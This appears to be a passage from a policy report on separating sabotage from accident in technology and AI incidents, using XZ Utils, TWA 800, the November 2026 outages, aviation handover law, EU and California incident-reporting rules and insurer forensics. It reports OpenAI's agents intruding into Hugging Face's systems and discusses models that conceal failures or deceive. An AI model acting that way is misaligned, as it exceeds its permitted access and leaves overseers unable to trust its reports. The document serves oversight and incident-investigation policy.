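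Engineers and security staff often work apart. Engineers see a slow or erratic system, security staff see unusual access, and neither group may know what the other has seen. Separate companies have the same problem. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems on July 16, 2026, before it knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Until OpenAI came forward on July 21, Hugging Face had signs of an attack but not the records that explained them, which were at OpenAI.

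Freund was not a security specialist, and he succeeded partly because he kept investigating a performance problem when it turned into a security problem. Companies can make such discoveries easier by giving staff a simple way to report anything odd. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### TWA Flight 800

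On July 17, 1996, a Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island about 12 minutes after it left New York for Paris, killing all 230 people on board. There were good reasons to suspect a bomb or a missile. The Atlanta Olympics were about to open, and a truck bomb had killed 19 American airmen in Saudi Arabia three weeks earlier. Many witnesses described a streak of light, and laboratories found traces of explosives on the wreckage. The FBI began a criminal investigation alongside the accident inquiry by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

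The FBI announced after 16 months that it had found no evidence of a crime. In August 2000, the NTSB concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in the centre wing tank. It thought a short circuit outside the tank had most likely ignited the vapour but could not be certain.

The traces of explosives were weaker evidence than they seemed, because they could have come from several innocent sources, including the military personnel and vehicles involved in the recovery and an earlier exercise for an explosives-detection dog. A bomb would have left pits and craters in the surrounding metal, and the NTSB found none. The streak of light was most likely the burning aircraft, still flying after the first explosion. Suspicion may also have shaped some of the testimony, since the FBI's suggested questions for witnesses included one about where a missile had been launched.

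Investigating a possible crime was still the right decision, because the probability of a crime was high enough and a bomber might have struck again. The criminal investigation did little damage to safety because the NTSB kept working during it. In December 1996, the NTSB recommended measures to reduce flammable vapour in fuel tanks. Waiting for the FBI to finish would have delayed those recommendations by about a year.

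### The outages of November 2026

Clusters of failures also arouse suspicion. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) and Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, give the explanations that the organisations offered:

| Date | Organisation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| November 12–13 | Microsoft | A defect from a July fix, a surge of traffic, and nearly 14% of capacity already offline |
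| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Two sites flooded the network with data, one of them during work on a new router |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| November 16 | United Airlines | An unspecified technology issue |
| November 17 | Apple | An internal update |
| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance |
| November 17 | Marriott | An unspecified technical issue |

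The FAA's problems affected 17 of its 22 en route control centres and grounded flights nationwide. *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (Chiacu, Alper and Stone, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress on November 18 that the outages were not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. Clayton added that their timing should raise questions. The FBI also found no evidence of malicious activity, according to *FBI Finds No Cyberattacks Behind Widespread Tech Outages* (Williams, 2026).

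Seven outages in six days are less remarkable than they seem. Suppose that two outages a week normally make national news and occur independently. The chance of seven or more in a particular six-day period is then about 1 in 500. But a year contains about 60 such periods, so the chance of at least one such cluster in a year is about 11%, and higher still if the six days can begin on any date.

Journalists also look harder once they have noticed a pattern. Only a few thousand of Apple's hundreds of millions of users reported problems, and their reports might not have made national news a week earlier. If attention doubles the number of outages reported, the chance of seven in a given six-day period rises to about 6%. These rates are invented, but the real ones would have to be very low for coincidence to be hard to believe.

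Outages can also have a shared cause that is not an attack. Senator Mark Warner blamed the outages on a rush to patch flaws that AI is finding faster than organisations can handle. The rush may well have contributed, but Hanson points out that it does not fit the explanations for all the outages, since Microsoft's defect dated from July and the FAA's trouble arose during router work. The Straits Times' *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’* (2026) also mentions layoffs as a possible reason systems had become less resilient.

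The official denials are only moderately strong evidence because they came within days, and sabotage can take longer to find. The XZ Utils backdoor was public for almost five weeks before anyone found it. The specific explanations are stronger evidence. Microsoft's preliminary report names three conditions that together account for the failure, and explains that load testing missed the defect because the tests had concentrated on weaker hardware. Accidents are therefore by far the best explanation. However, as Hanson notes, each organisation explained its own failure, and no federal agency has published an account that examines them together. An attacker who had used a common supplier would be easiest to find by comparing the cases.

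### Interested accusers and convenient culprits

Accusers sometimes have an interest in the accusation. One developer who accused Claude of sabotage had built a tool that sends users' work to rival models. Insurers can have an interest too. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck's insurers refused to pay its claim, arguing that the attack was an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023.

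Blaming a rogue individual can be convenient for a company because it suggests that everyone else did their jobs properly. ByteDance blamed an intern and xAI blamed unauthorised changes to Grok's prompt, and outsiders could not fully check either account. Sometimes it is more convenient to call the failure an accident, for instance when an attack would expose weak security or when the person responsible is a senior executive.

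An explanation may be true even if it benefits the company giving it, but the evidence for it should come from someone else. For example, an outsider should examine the access logs if the company blames an employee, and reproduce the failure if it blames a bug.

### When accident investigators hand over to the FBI

American law has a rule for cases like TWA 800. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, section 1131, an NTSB investigation normally has priority over any other federal agency's. Other agencies can take part, but not in deciding the probable cause. Congress added two exceptions in November 2000, ten weeks after the NTSB had finished its work on TWA 800:

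- If a federal law enforcement agency suspects an intentional criminal act and notifies the NTSB, the NTSB must take the necessary steps to preserve evidence of it.
- If the Attorney General, in consultation with the NTSB's chairman, determines that circumstances "reasonably indicate" such an act, the NTSB must give up its priority to the FBI.

The NTSB can continue its own investigation after a handover, and the agencies must promptly exchange relevant information. The rule handles the trade-off between missing sabotage and wrongly suspecting it fairly well. It requires evidence to be preserved on suspicion alone but sets a higher standard for a handover, which is more disruptive. A mistaken handover also does less harm because the search for a technical cause can continue.

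No equivalent exists for AI incidents, and copying the wording would not be enough:

| In aviation | What AI incidents would need |
|---|---|
| The NTSB investigates every civil aircraft accident | A permanent investigator with a legal right to traces, weights, training records and staff |
| The Attorney General decides when to hand over | Someone outside the company to make that decision |
| Suspicion triggers a duty to preserve evidence | A duty to copy logs, prompts and weights before a rollback |
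| The technical inquiry can continue | Engineers who keep testing ordinary causes during a security inquiry |
| The rule covers intentional criminal acts | A rule that also covers deliberate conduct by an AI system |

The last row is the hardest to fill. The FBI can investigate an outsider who plants a backdoor, but it may have nobody to charge if a model conceals a failure without being told to. That case needs specialists who can replay the model's runs, whether or not anyone has committed a crime. In a middle case, the company itself authorised the conduct, so it cannot be left to decide whether the threshold has been met.

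Two bills in Congress would each create an investigative board. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced on November 17, 2026, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reports that lawmakers are also proposing safeguards for the government's own AI agents. Senator Ed Markey's September bill would create an independent board with subpoena power. Both bills are in committee and will lapse if they do not pass by January 3, 2027.

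The record of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022, supports Markey's version on this point. The board had no subpoena power and relied on voluntary cooperation. None of its three completed reviews covered an accidental outage, although its charter allowed it to review incidents that involved no attacker. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, in the middle of an investigation into Chinese hacking, and the board has been empty since. Representative Andrew Garbarino objected that the board lacked safeguards against conflicts of interest. A new board would probably recruit from AI companies, so it would need such safeguards even more.

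### What the law requires on cause and intent

The EU has the most detailed reporting duty. Under the AI Act's *Article 73* (2024), the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due within 15 days. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or, as Latham & Watkins note, a widespread infringement.

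The causal link in question runs from the AI system to the harm, so the provider does not need to know why the system failed, or whether anyone wanted it to, before reporting. This is sensible because intent can take a long time to settle. In the TWA 800 case, the FBI took 16 months to drop its suspicion of a crime. But if the initial report does not address intent, a later one should, and the definition of a serious incident does not require such a follow-up.

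Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but does not have to keep a copy of the original system. This is the closest current AI law comes to a rule against destroying evidence. However, it covers only investigations, and an engineer who rolls back a version to restore service may not regard that as one.

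The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on these duties in September 2025 and later said it would finish the guidance during 2026. The draft excludes general-purpose models with systemic risk, whose developers report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office under Article 55. An earlier draft of the code of practice for those developers called for a root-cause analysis, but Ezell and colleagues observed in 2025 that the EU had not explained how to conduct one or what information to use.

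The draft guidance could also widen the gap between engineers and security staff. According to Latham & Watkins, operators in sectors with equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure, would use Article 73 only to report violations of fundamental rights. They would report everything else under their sector's rules, which for critical infrastructure are in NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but if an AI system in a power grid failed in a way that also violated people's rights, two authorities might each receive only part of the information about the failure.

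Article 73 of the AI Act was due to apply from August 2, 2026, and the postponement that the EU adopted in July does not mention it. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) identifies the postponement as Regulation 2026/1744, which delays the main obligations for high-risk systems. Paul Weiss gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for systems in listed sensitive areas and August 2, 2028, for other high-risk systems. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and section 1 contains the rules that define a high-risk system. A provider could therefore argue that Article 73 applies to nobody until those definitions do. It is uncertain whether a court would agree, but the duty may have little practical effect before December 2027.

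The rules for general-purpose models have gaps too. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act required the report in this case but may not require one in future cases.

California's SB 53 comes closer to addressing intent, because it makes some deception by a model reportable. It covers human saboteurs more narrowly. As Sidhu and colleagues quote the law, unauthorised modification of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an insider planted a backdoor and the company found it before anyone was hurt, that clause would not require a report. New York has adopted the same definition. A US House bill from June 2026 would make developers of advanced AI report serious safety failures and security breaches, according to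 PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026).

### Forensic reports for insurers

Insurers could demand better investigations without waiting for legislation, because they can withhold payment. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that they encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. They would also approve technical specialists in advance, train claims staff to understand AI, and pool incident data in a shared database with standard categories.

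The shared database would be particularly useful for judging clusters of failures. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a defect at one of them could cause simultaneous failures at many unconnected businesses. Each business might suspect an attack, but an insurer with reports from all of them could see that they used the same model version.

However, a forensic report written for an insurer may not be neutral. The same study advises insurers to exclude losses from failures at upstream model providers for now, because one such failure could produce more claims than they could pay. An insurer with that exclusion would save money if the report attributed the failure to the model. The policyholder should therefore have a copy of the evidence and the right to commission a second opinion.

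### When to open a security inquiry

A company does not have to exhaust every ordinary explanation before it considers sabotage. Some findings should start a small security inquiry while the engineers continue their own:

| Trigger | Case | First step |
|---|---|---|
| A fix leaves part of the symptom unexplained | XZ Utils, where slow logins remained after the memory errors had gone | Measure what remains and keep looking |
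| The innocent explanation comes from someone who controls the suspect component | XZ Utils, where Jia Tan blamed the compiler | Have someone else test the explanation |
| The software in use differs from the version that staff reviewed | XZ Utils, where only the packaged release activated the backdoor | Rebuild it from the reviewed code and compare |
| Investigators find a trace that accidents seldom leave | TWA 800, where laboratories found explosives | List innocent sources and look for other traces an attack would leave |
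| Several organisations fail within days | The November 2026 outages | Compare their suppliers, updates and access records |
| An outsider reports an attack that might match the company's own activity | Hugging Face, whose intruders were OpenAI's agents | Search the logs of the company's own agents |
| A company blames an individual whom outsiders cannot question | Grok's prompt change of May 2025 | Give an outsider the access logs |

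These triggers would cause many false alarms. TWA 800 and the November outages would each have set off a trigger, although neither seems to have been deliberate. The false alarms are acceptable because every first step in the table involves preserving or comparing evidence, without accusing anyone. The steps can also help when there is no saboteur. In the Claude Code case of spring 2026, measuring what remained of the problem after the first fix would have led investigators to the clearing bug.
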